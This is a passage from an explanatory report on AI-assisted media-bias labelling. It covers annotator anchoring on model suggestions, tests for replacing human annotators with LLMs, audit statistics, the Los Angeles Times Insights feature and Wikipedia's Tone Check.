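| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| Excerpts labeled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

(The last two rows use the plain-text suggestions.)

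The suggestions did not save time, although the groups that saw them also had to rate their helpfulness, which may explain the extra seconds. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions with clear answers. People adopted most of the suggestions even when told they came from AI. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 led to a similar but smaller shift.

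Some of the shift toward GPT-4's labels may have been an improvement. With 20 labels to consider, people could easily forget one, and a suggestion could remind them. The experiment had no independent answer key, so there is no way to tell useful reminders from undue influence. Either way, the suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude. A researcher using the unassisted labels would find that people rarely based vaccine decisions on data, while one using the assisted labels would find that data was among the more common motives.

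Researchers can tell whether reviewers miss real errors when the task has right answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI suggestions but had written them by hand, with deliberate mistakes. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Judging media bias is more like applying those rules than spotting swapped digits.

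People with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than skeptics did. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no clear difference. When reviewers had to enter the right figure each time they rejected a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy hardly changed. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results do not show whether people would have done better without them.

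Other studies are more reassuring. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators accepted about 70% of suggested labels in both rounds, and those who saw suggestions were more accurate, so good suggestions can help. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines text and images, found almost the same agreement among annotators with a model's hints (kappa 0.59) as without them (0.57). This is some evidence against strong anchoring, which would normally raise agreement. But the same annotators had worked with the hints before labelling without them, and may have learned to label as the model does. Agreement among annotators also does not show whether their labels had moved toward the model's.

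The design of the review form may matter. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, makes reviewers choose a label from the full list instead of approving or rejecting the model's, so disagreeing takes no more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues' results support this approach. But reviewers still see the model's label, so they can anchor on it. It is safer to have people record their own label before they see the model's.

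### Why accuracy against reviewed labels is inflated

Suppose a detector and independent annotators agree on 70 of 100 articles. If the annotators instead see the detector's labels first and accept half of the 30 they would otherwise have rejected, measured accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. The detector has not improved; the increase comes from its labels' influence on the annotators.

GPT-4's F1 score rose this way in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, as did Llama's, which went from 0.44 to 0.79. Both models gained more than 0.3 although their labels had not changed. Machine suggestions also inflate agreement between annotators, because people who see the same suggestion tend to give the same answer. A high alpha is then weak evidence that the instructions are clear.

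Developers who train a new detector on the reviewed labels also pass on some of the old one's mistakes.

Having people review a model's labels is still useful for finding obvious faults, as in the daily topic checks at Pennsylvania or volunteers' review of Wikipedia's tone model. To estimate the model's accuracy, a team also needs labels from people who have not seen its answers.

### Testing whether an LLM can replace an annotator

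A team that cannot afford five annotators might hire four and use an LLM as the fifth. In 2025, researchers proposed two statistical tests of such replacements. Both measure how well the LLM's labels fit with the human annotators' labels, because there are no known correct labels to compare them with.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) compares agreement within a human team before and after an LLM replaces one member. The researchers repeat the swap for each person and average the results. The LLM passes if the change is smaller than an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant.

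An ordinary significance test cannot establish this, since a small study may miss a large difference. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and agreement falls from 0.40 to 0.39 when the LLM joins. The LLM passes if the plausible range for the change is −0.03 to +0.01. It fails if the range is −0.09 to +0.07, because the drop could then be larger than 0.05.

He et al. base the margin on how much people differ. They measure agreement in two separate human groups and multiply the difference by a fraction such as 0.5. GPT-4o mini passed the test on film ratings but failed it on the truthfulness of political statements.

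| Krippendorff's alpha | Film ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| One person replaced by GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| One person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |

The failure on political statements does not show that GPT-4o mini was a poor annotator, since agreement barely changed. Even random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, much less than the margin, so the test had little power to separate a useful annotator from a useless one. The film result is also problematic because its p-values tended to fall as the researchers drew more random resamples from the same data, which adds no new evidence.

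*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test that compares an LLM with each human annotator in turn to see which agrees better with the remaining annotators. The LLM gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if, with that allowance, it does better than at least half the annotators.

Both tests need the same people to label many of the same texts, which crowdworkers rarely do. He and colleagues considered MBIC, the crowd-labeled set of news sentences, but it did not meet their requirements. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the same people to label many of the same texts. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the LLM's and compares agreement before and after. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth of its original level. If a team's alpha is 0.40, as in BABE,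 disagreement is 0.60, so the LLM could lower alpha by 0.06, to 0.34. Unlike He and colleagues' test, this one also passes an LLM that raises agreement.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Results varied widely by task, with every LLM passing on one text dataset and none passing on persuasion or on a hate speech dataset. About 100 texts were often enough to determine whether an LLM passed, so a newsroom could run the test on its own articles in a few days.

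The test's results are harder to interpret when human annotators barely agree. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random started passing the test once human alpha fell below 0.1, and the researchers advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. MBIC's crowdworkers reached 0.21. In the definitions experiment, alpha was below 0.2 for three of the four categories of bias, so passing the test on those categories would mean little.

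In another simulation, a large and a small group of annotators held different views, and an LLM that followed the large group usually passed. If most of a team leans left, an LLM with the same lean could therefore look like an ideal annotator. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the LLM separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per text from each group.

### How label errors change a study's conclusion

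Even if an LLM passes a replacement test, a study based on its labels can still reach the wrong conclusion, depending on how the LLM's errors are distributed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random errors mostly make real patterns look weaker, while systematic errors can push results in one direction.

*Benchmark Illusion* shows this with a simulated drug study in which annotators read patients' notes for side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.00.

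| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produced the result closest to the truth. Similarly, a detector could score well overall but distort a comparison of outlets if it missed loaded words mainly in left-leaning ones.

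In the paper's reanalysis of Russian television news, estimates for Putin varied by LLM, and the results for Russian officials in general conflicted even more sharply. Crowdworkers' labels had linked officials to good economic news more than to bad, but labels from two of the eight LLMs reversed that finding. Either the LLMs or the crowdworkers might have been wrong, but a researcher who used only one LLM would not have known that the result was in doubt.

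In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often conclusions change when LLM labels replace human labels. They collected 13 million labels from 18 LLMs on 37 social science tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, running the same analysis on human labels and on LLM labels.

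GPT-4o, the best of the models, produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. It missed or reversed 36% of the differences that the human labels showed. The average of these two rates is 31%. This average was about 50% for the smallest models, and above 65% for some models on tasks involving political ideology or framing, which are the closest to media bias.

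These rates probably overstate the harm somewhat. Errors were most common near the 0.05 significance threshold, where a p-value of 0.04 from human labels and 0.06 from an LLM's labels count as opposite conclusions even though the evidence is nearly the same. Two careful human teams would also differ at times, and newer models would probably do better than the old ones tested. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which studies of media bias cannot do so easily.

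Baumann and colleagues found that high accuracy offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Human agreement did not predict the risk either. This seems to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that people and LLMs struggle with the same texts, but that study compared individual labels, while Baumann and colleagues compared conclusions after removing most of the disagreement.

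A dishonest researcher could try several models and prompts and report only the one that gives the desired answer. For 94% of hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a model that does not exist yet, so that nobody can tune a prompt to it.

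### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, people check randomly chosen texts to estimate how often the detector is wrong. The main argument for audits is the mathematics of random sampling, which applies however accurate the detector is.

The sample used in an audit determines which errors it can find. In an example from *LLM_annotate* (2026), a program for labeling fictional characters, a researcher reviewed 100 random labels and judged 95% correct, with a plausible range of 89% to 98%. This check could not find labels that the model should have given but didn't. An audit of flagged articles likewise measures precision but not recall. To find missed bias, people must also read articles that the detector passed. If it passed 9,000 articles and a check of 100 finds two that are biased, the best estimate is 180 missed articles, but the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 630.

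An audit can also correct the detector's overall figures. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method that gives valid uncertainty ranges without any assumptions about the model. For a simple rate of bias, with each biased text counted as 1 and each acceptable text as 0, the formula is:

corrected rate = detector's average over all texts + average of (human label − detector label) on the random sample

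Suppose a detector flags 30% of 10,000 articles. People then label 400 other articles, drawn at random from the same sources. The detector flags 12% of these that people don't, and people flag 4% that the detector doesn't. People's overall rate is therefore 12 − 4, or 8, percentage points lower than the detector's, so the corrected rate is 30 − 8, or 22%.

The standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, depends on both sets of articles. The labels differ on 16% of the sample, so the variance of the difference is 0.16 − 0.08², or 0.1536. The variance of the detector's flags is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21.

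standard error = √(0.1536 ÷ 400 + 0.21 ÷ 10,000) = 0.020, or 2.0 points

The table compares this detector with one that agrees with people more often.

| | Weaker detector | Stronger detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the detector | 12% | 3% |
| Flagged only by people | 4% | 1% |
| Corrected rate | 22% | 28% |
| Standard error of the corrected rate | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Standard error from the 400 human labels alone | 2.1 points | 2.2 points |

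The weaker detector adds almost nothing to the human labels. The stronger one halves the uncertainty, which would otherwise take about 1,700 human labels.

Researchers can get more from a weak detector by giving it less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that multiplies every detector label by a chosen weight. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the detector. With a weight of 0.5, the standard error with the weaker detector would fall from 2.0 points to about 1.7. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping an LLM's probabilities, instead of reducing them to yes or no, can also make better use of the human labels.

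Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections. Both sharply reduced false findings, but they missed far more real differences than simply mixing human and LLM labels did. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used an LLM. It therefore makes sense for researchers to calculate the standard error with and without the detector, and to use the detector only if it lowers the error.

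The people who label the sample must not see the detector's labels. If they saw them and accepted half of those they would otherwise have rejected, the disagreements in the weaker detector's column would shrink to 6% and 2%. The corrected rate would then be 26% instead of 22%, and it would look more precise despite being wrong, because its standard error would be smaller.

Even a blind sample corrects only the average, so the formula does not identify which of the 3,000 flagged articles are false positives. The correction also treats the human labels as the standard, so it keeps any errors the annotators share. A single correction may be wrong for individual outlets, and a researcher comparing ten outlets would have to correct each one separately. With 40 of the 400 labels for each outlet, the weaker detector's standard error would be about six points, too large to reveal most differences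 between outlets.

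## The Los Angeles Times's political labels on opinion articles

On March 3, 2025, the *Los Angeles Times* began attaching AI-generated political labels to some of its opinion articles. The feature, called Insights, also summarized each article and listed opposing views. Editors did not check any of this before readers saw it. A day later, the paper removed Insights from a column about the Ku Klux Klan. Most of the criticism was about the opposing views, so it is little evidence of whether the political labels were accurate.

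### What the paper launched

Patrick Soon-Shiong, a medical entrepreneur, has owned the paper since 2018. In *A letter to readers* (2025), he wrote that Insights would show readers a wide range of perspectives alongside an article's own position, which he believed would help them "navigate the issues facing this nation." In October 2024 he had blocked the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris, and three of its six editorial writers resigned in protest. Critics accused him of trying to please Donald Trump, which he denied. Many readers therefore already had a view of his motives before they saw the labels.

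The Los Angeles Times introduced a "Voices" tag for anything written from a point of view, including reviews and news commentary as well as columns and editorials. At the same time, it added Insights to some Voices articles, but not to news reports.

Clicking the Insights button took readers to the bottom of the article. Euronews (2025) tried it on a piece urging Democrats to match Trump's connection with working-class voters. Insights labeled the piece center left, summarized its points and listed some opposing ones.

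TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reports that, by the newspaper's own account, no editor or journalist reviewed this material before publication. Reilly's *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK* reports that Soon-Shiong told CNN there was some human oversight, but that the team could hardly validate every response in real time. The two accounts differ slightly but are compatible if staff looked at some of the output after it appeared. The newspaper also asked readers to help check the material by reporting errors.

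### Who supplied the technology

News reports differ on who built Insights. The A.V. Club's *It didn't take long for the L.A. Times' new AI to defend* credits Particle, a start-up with a news app, while Futurism attributes the opposing views to Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Reilly describes an in-house system called Graphene, and the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles Times offers AI-generated dissents on opinion pieces* (2025) cites a "Reasoning Engine" that Soon-Shiong patented.

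Much of the confusion disappears once the parts of the feature are separated.

| Part of Insights | What readers saw | Most likely supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Political label | Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right or Right | Particle |
| Summary | The article's main ideas | Perplexity |
| "Different views on the topic" | Opposing arguments, with sources | Perplexity |

Strong evidence links Particle to the political grades. The Los Angeles Times named it as a partner for them in its launch-day explainer, and Particle published a post the same day about its article ratings "now appearing on L.A. Times Insights." The newspaper was less specific about Perplexity, saying in the explainer that it helped identify the ideas in an article. Gizmodo's *LA Times Will Label Opinion Articles With AI-Powered Bias Meter* adds that Perplexity's models generated the counterarguments.

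Graphene's role is less clear. It is the newspaper's content management system, the software that stores and publishes articles, so it may only have displayed what the two companies supplied. But Soon-Shiong told CNN that Graphene itself determined an article's bias, using a scale developed from decades of the newspaper's own articles. If so, the label had a second source that the explainer left out. The newspaper has not published the model, the instructions or any test results, so outsiders cannot check whether Graphene rated the articles. They also cannot compare the labels with human ratings, as the Pennsylvania researchers did in published work on their own labels.

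### The column about the Klan

Gustavo Arellano's February 25 column marked 100 years since Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles, removed four Klan members from its council. He called the Klan's presence "a stain" on the city and argued that Anaheim should remember it.

Insights added three notes under the heading "Different views on the topic." One stated that local histories sometimes present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change rather than an "explicitly hate-driven movement," and ended with the words "minimizing its ideological threat." Another reported that critics thought the focus on the Klan distracted from Anaheim's present identity as a diverse city. Futurism also describes a point that some people in the area saw no "formal proof" against the Klan.

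Ryan Mac, a *New York Times* reporter, posted the notes on March 4 and wrote that the AI had "'well, actually'-ed the KKK." The *Los Angeles Times* removed Insights from the column within hours but left it on other articles. When CNN interviewed Soon-Shiong later that day, he had seen neither the column nor the notes. He said the removal showed the system had "checks and balances." It did show that the paper could remove a bad note quickly, but the paper had already published the note, and a reporter at another newspaper had drawn attention to it.

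Arellano disagreed with the many headlines reporting that the AI had defended the Klan. His first reaction was that the "AI actually got that right," because people in Orange County had played down the Klan for a century. In a follow-up on March 7, he pointed out that news reports had quoted only part of the note. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter* says he italicized the last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat," which turn the sentence into a criticism of the local histories. CNN and the Associated Press both left those words out of their reports.

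The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) quotes Arellano as calling the other two notes "wildly out of context." He compared Insights to a comments section, which readers can use or ignore.

The paper's managing editor, Hector Becerra, told staff in April that the note did not defend the Klan, but that its wording was so passive and "almost, like, backwards" that some people misread it. That is fair, but the heading probably misled readers just as much. A reader who sees a sentence under "Different views" expects it to oppose the column, and this one supported it. Even a careful reader would have had to work out that the software had put an accurate statement in the wrong place. An editor could have caught the mistake in a minute by checking whether each note disagreed with the column.

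The task itself may also be a problem, because software that must find an opposing view will tend to supply one even when few serious ones exist or when the article is mostly a historical account. The transit dispute in Millbrook has two reasonable sides, but the arguments over whether a town should remember its Klan councilmen are more lopsided, and a list of "different views" doesn't show how much support each has. This is the false balance that the Pennsylvania researchers say their own tool cannot detect.

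Reilly cites a review by Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, which found that some opposing views also had weak or duplicated sources and that some cited articles did not contain the point attributed to them. The opposing view on an article about Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires left out his threat to withhold federal aid.

### Errors in the political labels

None of these faults is relevant to the political labels, which came from a different supplier and served a different purpose. The evidence on the labels is much more limited, consisting of two disputed cases and one small check by a competitor.

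Insights labeled the wildfire article, by the Republican consultant Scott Jennings, centrist despite its right-leaning arguments. The other article was by Matt Lewis, who calls himself a Reagan Republican and once worked for Tucker Carlson's *Daily Caller*. He wrote that callousness was a central feature of Trump's second administration. Insights labeled the column center-left, which amused Lewis, according to *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*, an Associated Press report in the *Dayton Daily News*.

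The Lewis label may be right, because it describes the column rather than Lewis himself, and a column attacking Trump's deportation policy does align with Democratic positions. But the software may also have treated any criticism of Trump as left-wing, as some crowdworkers did in the BiasLab pilot. That is a mistake because conservatives can criticize Trump for conservative reasons. A swap test that replaces Trump with a Democratic president could show whether the software treats the two parties alike.

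AllSides checked 33 of the newspaper's labels and placed more than a third of the articles further left than Insights had. Its chief executive, John Gable, concluded that the labels were biased to the left because they made left-leaning articles look more moderate than they were. AllSides had an interest in the result, as Gable discloses, because it sells bias ratings and had worked with the newspaper from November 2024 to February 2025, before the newspaper launched a feature built on other technology.

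The bigger weakness is that he does not report how many articles AllSides placed further right. It placed at least 12 further left. If it placed only two further right, a leftward split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming each disagreement was equally likely to go in either direction. If it placed nine further right, a leftward split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, and the check would be weak evidence of any slant.

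Even a real gap could come from a classifier that pulls every article toward the center, since most of the paper's opinion articles lean left and would look too moderate. Such a classifier would also make the few conservative articles look too moderate, as seems to have happened with Jennings. GPT-3.5 showed the same tendency in the tests by Lin and colleagues. To distinguish a leftward slant from a pull toward the center, AllSides would need to check a similar number of conservative articles.

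### The bias meter and the status of Insights

In December 2024, Soon-Shiong told Jennings on a podcast that the paper was developing a "bias meter" to show readers the level of bias in any news story. He later said the meter would cover only editorials and opinion columns. The union representing the paper's journalists objected that he had accused his staff of bias without offering evidence.

In April 2025, Becerra told staff, "Thank God there is no real bias meter." TheWrap first reported that the paper had dropped its AI labels, then updated the story to say that the meter had never launched and that Insights was still in use. The meter and Insights differ clearly for news articles, which never carried labels, but only slightly for opinion articles, which Insights rated on a left-to-right scale much as the revised plan had proposed. Several news outlets understandably called Insights a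 bias meter.

It is unclear whether the feature is still in use. The last clear reports of labels on new articles date from April 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Times Insights* page was still online in July 2026, describing the service in the present tense and inviting feedback, so the paper had not publicly withdrawn the feature, but the page may have been out of date.

### Whether the label measures bias

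Before the launch, Sisi Wei, an executive at the news organizations CalMatters and The Markup, argued that "bias meter" was the wrong name for such a tool. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *System error* (2025), she called it "more of an 'ideology classifier,'" which avoids the harder question of what counts as biased and to whom.

She was right about the feature that the Times released. The label measures political lean, so the Millbrook column on paying for buses through taxes would get the same one whether or not it treated the transit agency fairly. The Times also said that Insights "makes no judgment on the quality of any piece of journalism." But a reader who has heard about a "bias meter" for months may well take the label as a judgment of quality.

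Some critics doubt that the label is useful even as a measure of ideology. Michael Davis, a research fellow at UTS, activated Insights on a column and saw the label "center left," which didn't surprise him. He suspects that the label would please readers who already agree and drive away the rest. Mariel Garza, who ran the paper's editorials until she resigned over the Harris decision, called the idea "kind of an insult to intelligence."

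People often reach an article through a link, without knowing the writer or even noticing that the piece is opinion. The Voices tag helps them recognize opinion, and a political label may help those who don't know the writer. Gable supports labels as a form of transparency if a politically balanced group of people sets the standard. Lewis, despite the label he received, liked the additional context and found the counterpoints "very fair."

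Gable also argues that the paper labeled the wrong articles, because balance matters most in news. Readers would learn more from a label on a news report, since they expect a column to take a side and may not notice when a report does. But a mistaken label would also do more harm there, because calling a reporter center-left amounts to a public accusation of failing at the job, which it doesn't for a columnist. David Folkenflik, NPR's media correspondent, warned that a bias meter could invite lawsuits against the paper. Restricting the labels to opinion was sensible, given how little testing the paper has published.

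Jack Bandy, a computer scientist at Transylvania University, suggested improving the design by having the software show the reason for its rating, for example by displaying that an article uses "illegal alien" four times and that the phrase is more common in anti-immigrant rhetoric. Readers could then check the claim and decide whether it mattered.

### What labels do to readers

Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, predicts that the labels will make opinion articles less persuasive "by increasing the cost of changing your mind." A conservative who finds a column convincing and then sees it labeled "Center Left" may feel that agreeing means joining the other side. Benton argues for this prediction but does not test it. The Times has released no data on how readers responded, though experiments elsewhere give some idea of what to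 expect.

The study closest to the Los Angeles Times's case is *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (2022), by Spinde and colleagues. They gave 985 people a biased news article, either liberal or conservative, with any combination of three aids: a warning about media bias, highlighting of biased passages and a political classification of the article. The warning and the highlighting made people more aware of the bias. The political classification, the aid most like the newspaper's label, had no effect. None of the three aids changed people's attitudes.

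Every article in that experiment was biased, so greater awareness was always the right response. The experiment did not test whether a warning would also make people suspicious of fair reporting, which is a serious risk for a newspaper that wants to rebuild trust.

Political labels can also affect what people choose to read. *To Label or Not to Label* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports a controlled experiment with labels showing an article's political stance. Such labels are meant to encourage people to explore opposing views, but the experiment found that they may strengthen readers' tendency to choose articles they agree with. The labels also made some fake news look more trustworthy. The Los Angeles Times's labels may be less prone to the first problem, because readers saw them only after opening an article and clicking a button.

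Credibility labels have a slightly better record. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues studied people who had source ratings added to their social media feeds and search results. After three weeks, the researchers could not detect any average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. The heaviest consumers of misinformation, the group it is most important for such labels to reach, showed signs of improvement. The ratings measured the reliability of whole outlets, so the result applies only loosely to political labels on single articles.

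Readers seem to benefit more from marks on specific passages, which also helped people in *Enhancing Media Literacy*. Together, these studies support Bandy's design over the newspaper's. Highlighting a phrase shows readers what to look for next time instead of just telling them which side an article takes.

The Los Angeles Times could have tested this at little expense by showing the label to a random half of readers, then comparing how long each group read, whether they opened the opposing views and, in a short survey, how fair they thought the column was. A second comparison, with and without the opposing views, would have shown which part of Insights caused any effect.

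### Bias checks before publication

A newsroom can also use a detector privately to find problems before publication. AllSides sells the Bias Checker, which flags possible bias as a journalist writes. Gable compares it to Grammarly, the writing assistant. Some clients have built AllSides tools into their publishing software. The company also conducts audits in which people from different parts of a client's audience react to the client's articles.

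Using the tool privately in a newsroom avoids some of the harm of public labels. If it wrongly flags "rammed through" in a quotation from a Millbrook councilor, the reporter can dismiss the flag in a few seconds and readers never see it. But if an editor treats a low bias score as a target, reporters would have a reason to soften accurate sentences.

Gable names *Newsweek*, Spectrum News and Straight Arrow News as clients that have used the company's systems with "fantastic results." He writes that all three have earned Center or balanced ratings and that their audiences have grown.

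Neither result is good evidence that the tools work. AllSides issues the ratings and sells the tools, so a newsroom that edits its articles to satisfy the Bias Checker is likely to get a good rating from AllSides whether or not its journalism has become fairer. Outlets that hire such a company may also have been close to the center already. Audience growth has many causes, and Gable provides no before-and-after figures and no comparison with similar outlets that did not use the tools.

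Data on how newsroom bias checks affect published articles are missing. A useful trial would randomly assign stories to be edited with or without the tool. A politically mixed group of readers would then rate the published versions without knowing which had been edited with the tool. The newsroom would also record how often reporters accepted a suggestion and what they removed, because an edit can remove loaded words and also make the text less informative.

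### When neutral editing removes people

There is some evidence for the last of those risks. AI editing toward neutrality reduced the presence of relevant voices in human-rights stories, according to a study presented at RANLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

Suppose that in the Millbrook report, a cleaner who takes four buses a day tells the reporter that the fare rise is "a punishment for being poor." A detector that looks for loaded words may flag the phrase even though it is a quotation. An AI editor asked to make the report neutral could replace it with "some passengers expressed concern about affordability." The new sentence contains no loaded words, but it omits the cleaner and the reason she was angry. The editor would leave the transit agency's statement about its budget unchanged because it was already in neutral language.

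In this example, the edit removes lexical bias that didn't come from the reporter and introduces selection bias in favor of the agency. A detector that evaluates one sentence at a time would score the edited version as an improvement. The effect could be worse in human-rights reporting, where victims often describe their experiences in emotional language and officials usually don't.

Newsrooms can reduce this risk by preventing the software from changing quotations or removing named speakers. They can also count the speakers in each version, which software like the Pennsylvania system could do automatically. An editor still has to compare the two versions to check that the important quotations remain, because a count can't show that.

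## Wikipedia's Tone Check for new editors

Tone Check is a prompt in Wikipedia's editing software. When a newcomer writes something that looks promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective, the prompt suggests revising the tone before the text is published. It does not change the text, and the writer can decline the suggestion. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's software, began testing Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025 and made it a default feature there in 2026.

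### Advice instead of removal

Under Wikipedia's Neutral Point of View policy, editors should not state opinions as facts and should prefer nonjudgmental language. An experienced volunteer who finds an edit that breaks the policy can revert it, which restores the earlier version of the page. Reverting takes the volunteer's time and can discourage a newcomer who had never heard of the rule. An advisory prompt is meant to prevent this by showing writers the rule before anyone has to enforce it.

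Wikipedia's *Edit check/Tone Check* cites an October 2024 analysis of text that newer volunteers had added to English Wikipedia. The analysis found that 56% of these additions contained "peacock words," Wikipedia's name for puffery such as "iconic," and that other editors reverted 22% of those. Wikimedia Foundation's *Tone Check* puts that rate seven percentage points above the rate for additions without such words, which implies that editors reverted 15% of the latter.

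Going by these figures, better wording alone could prevent only a minority of reverts. Out of 100 additions, volunteers would revert about 12 of the 56 with peacock words and seven of the 44 without. If the peacock words caused the whole difference in revert rates, removing them all would prevent about four of those 19 reverts. The true number is probably lower, because a newcomer who writes "world-renowned" may also have left out a source.

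A simple word list would probably make a poor detector, because it would flag more than half of all additions, and volunteers left nearly four in five of those it flagged in place.

### How the prompt works

Tone Check uses BERT, the small language model that Spinde and colleagues also trained on BABE. The software sends new text to the model, which returns a verdict and a probability. The Wikimedia Foundation's code sets the default threshold for showing the prompt at 0.8. Only a comparison with people's judgments could establish whether the model is right 80% of the time when it returns a probability of 0.8. Each Wikipedia can set its own threshold, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Document Tone Check model confidence threshold configurability on mediawiki.org*.

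Suppose a newcomer adds "The town's iconic market hall is a must-see for any visitor" to an article about Millbrook. Tone Check displays a card suggesting that the writer consider revising the tone. The writer can change the sentence or decline and give a reason, such as that the advice is irrelevant. The card can appear during writing and again just before publication. If the model is slow to return a result, the writer can publish without waiting.

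Tone Check detects only biased wording. It does not check whether an article covers views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, which Wikipedia's policy also requires.

### Training and volunteer evaluation

The Wikimedia Foundation's machine-learning team used templates, the notices that editors attach to articles with known problems, to collect training examples. The labels therefore come from the community whose rules the model applies, which is an advantage over labels from crowdworkers. But a notice may cover a whole article without identifying the sentence at fault, and the team later found that some edits in the data did not contain the text with the tone problem.

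After an internal review, the Wikimedia Foundation asked volunteers to check the model's judgments. In *Invite volunteers to review Peacock language model (v1)*, the Foundation planned to have at least three reviewers per language, and ideally five or more, judge edits from the previous 12 months. It chose a tool that showed each edit in context and let reviewers answer yes or no. The first round covered English, French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. If reviewers saw the model's verdict before giving their own, it may have swayed their answers.

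A second round, in fall 2025, had flawed samples. Wikimedia Foundation's *Enable volunteer evaluation of Tone Check model in additional languages* describes a plan to give volunteers 150 edits per language, half of them flagged by the model where possible. A member of the team then noticed that some of the Hebrew edits only added references and many of the Arabic ones only added category labels. Some Romanian edits also only added references. Such edits have no tone to judge, so rating them doesn't test the model.

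For Dutch and German, the team replaced the samples with examples from the model's training and validation data, which were more likely to contain real tone problems. A model usually does better on text it was trained on, so high agreement on these examples would be weak evidence that it works well on new edits.

The original samples could also have made the model look more or less accurate than it is. The team searched for edits whose comments mentioned peacock language, and it favored high-confidence predictions, which probably made the edits easier to judge than usual. But the model's average confidence in the edits it flagged ranged from 0.58 in Latvian to 0.82 in Italian, the only language where it wasn't below 0.8. Many of those edits would never have triggered the prompt at the default threshold. The samples were also small. With 75 flagged edits, a measured precision of 80% has a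 margin of error of about nine points either way.

By 2026 the model supported 17 languages. The Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Request* proposes collecting about 1,000 labeled examples for each additional language. The model has to apply each Wikipedia's own rules on biased language, so good results in one language do not guarantee them in another. Wikipedias with detailed policies and well-organized examples of biased text will be easier to add.

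### Objections from experienced editors

On June 10, 2025, about 15 volunteers from English Wikipedia discussed Tone Check with Foundation staff. MediaWiki's *Editing team/Community Conversations* records three ways they thought it could backfire:

- **Coaching.** Someone paid to promote Millbrook could keep rewording the sentence about the market hall until the card disappeared. "The market hall draws visitors from across the region" sounds neutral but may be just as promotional.
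- **Loss of a warning sign.** Volunteers who look for hidden conflicts of interest use promotional language as a clue. If the prompt removes the clue, they may never investigate the writer.
- **Misuse of the model.** Because the model is open source, people could run it on their own computers and use it to produce biased text that Wikipedia's tools would miss.

The third objection applies to any openly released detector, and exploiting such a detector takes some skill. The first two are more serious because the prompt gives feedback to everyone who sees it. How much they matter depends on how many of those people are editing in bad faith, which the Wikimedia Foundation proposed to estimate in a separate task.

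Participants in the discussion also suggested remedies. Volunteers could turn the prompt off for articles that attract bad-faith editing, such as those on companies or conflicts. The software could limit how often one person sees the prompt, or show patrollers the reasons people gave for declining it. It could also tag edits that trigger the model, which the Wikimedia Foundation planned to do with public tags. These would restore much of the warning sign, provided they remain after the writer tones the text down.

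Wikimedia Foundation staff also set up adversarial testing, in which people look for cases where the model fails. As a result, the Foundation changed the card to make the model's uncertainty clearer and discussed the weak cases with volunteers. The clearer wording should help honest newcomers resist mistaken advice, but it will not stop promoters from using the card to learn how to make promotional text sound neutral.

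### The randomized test

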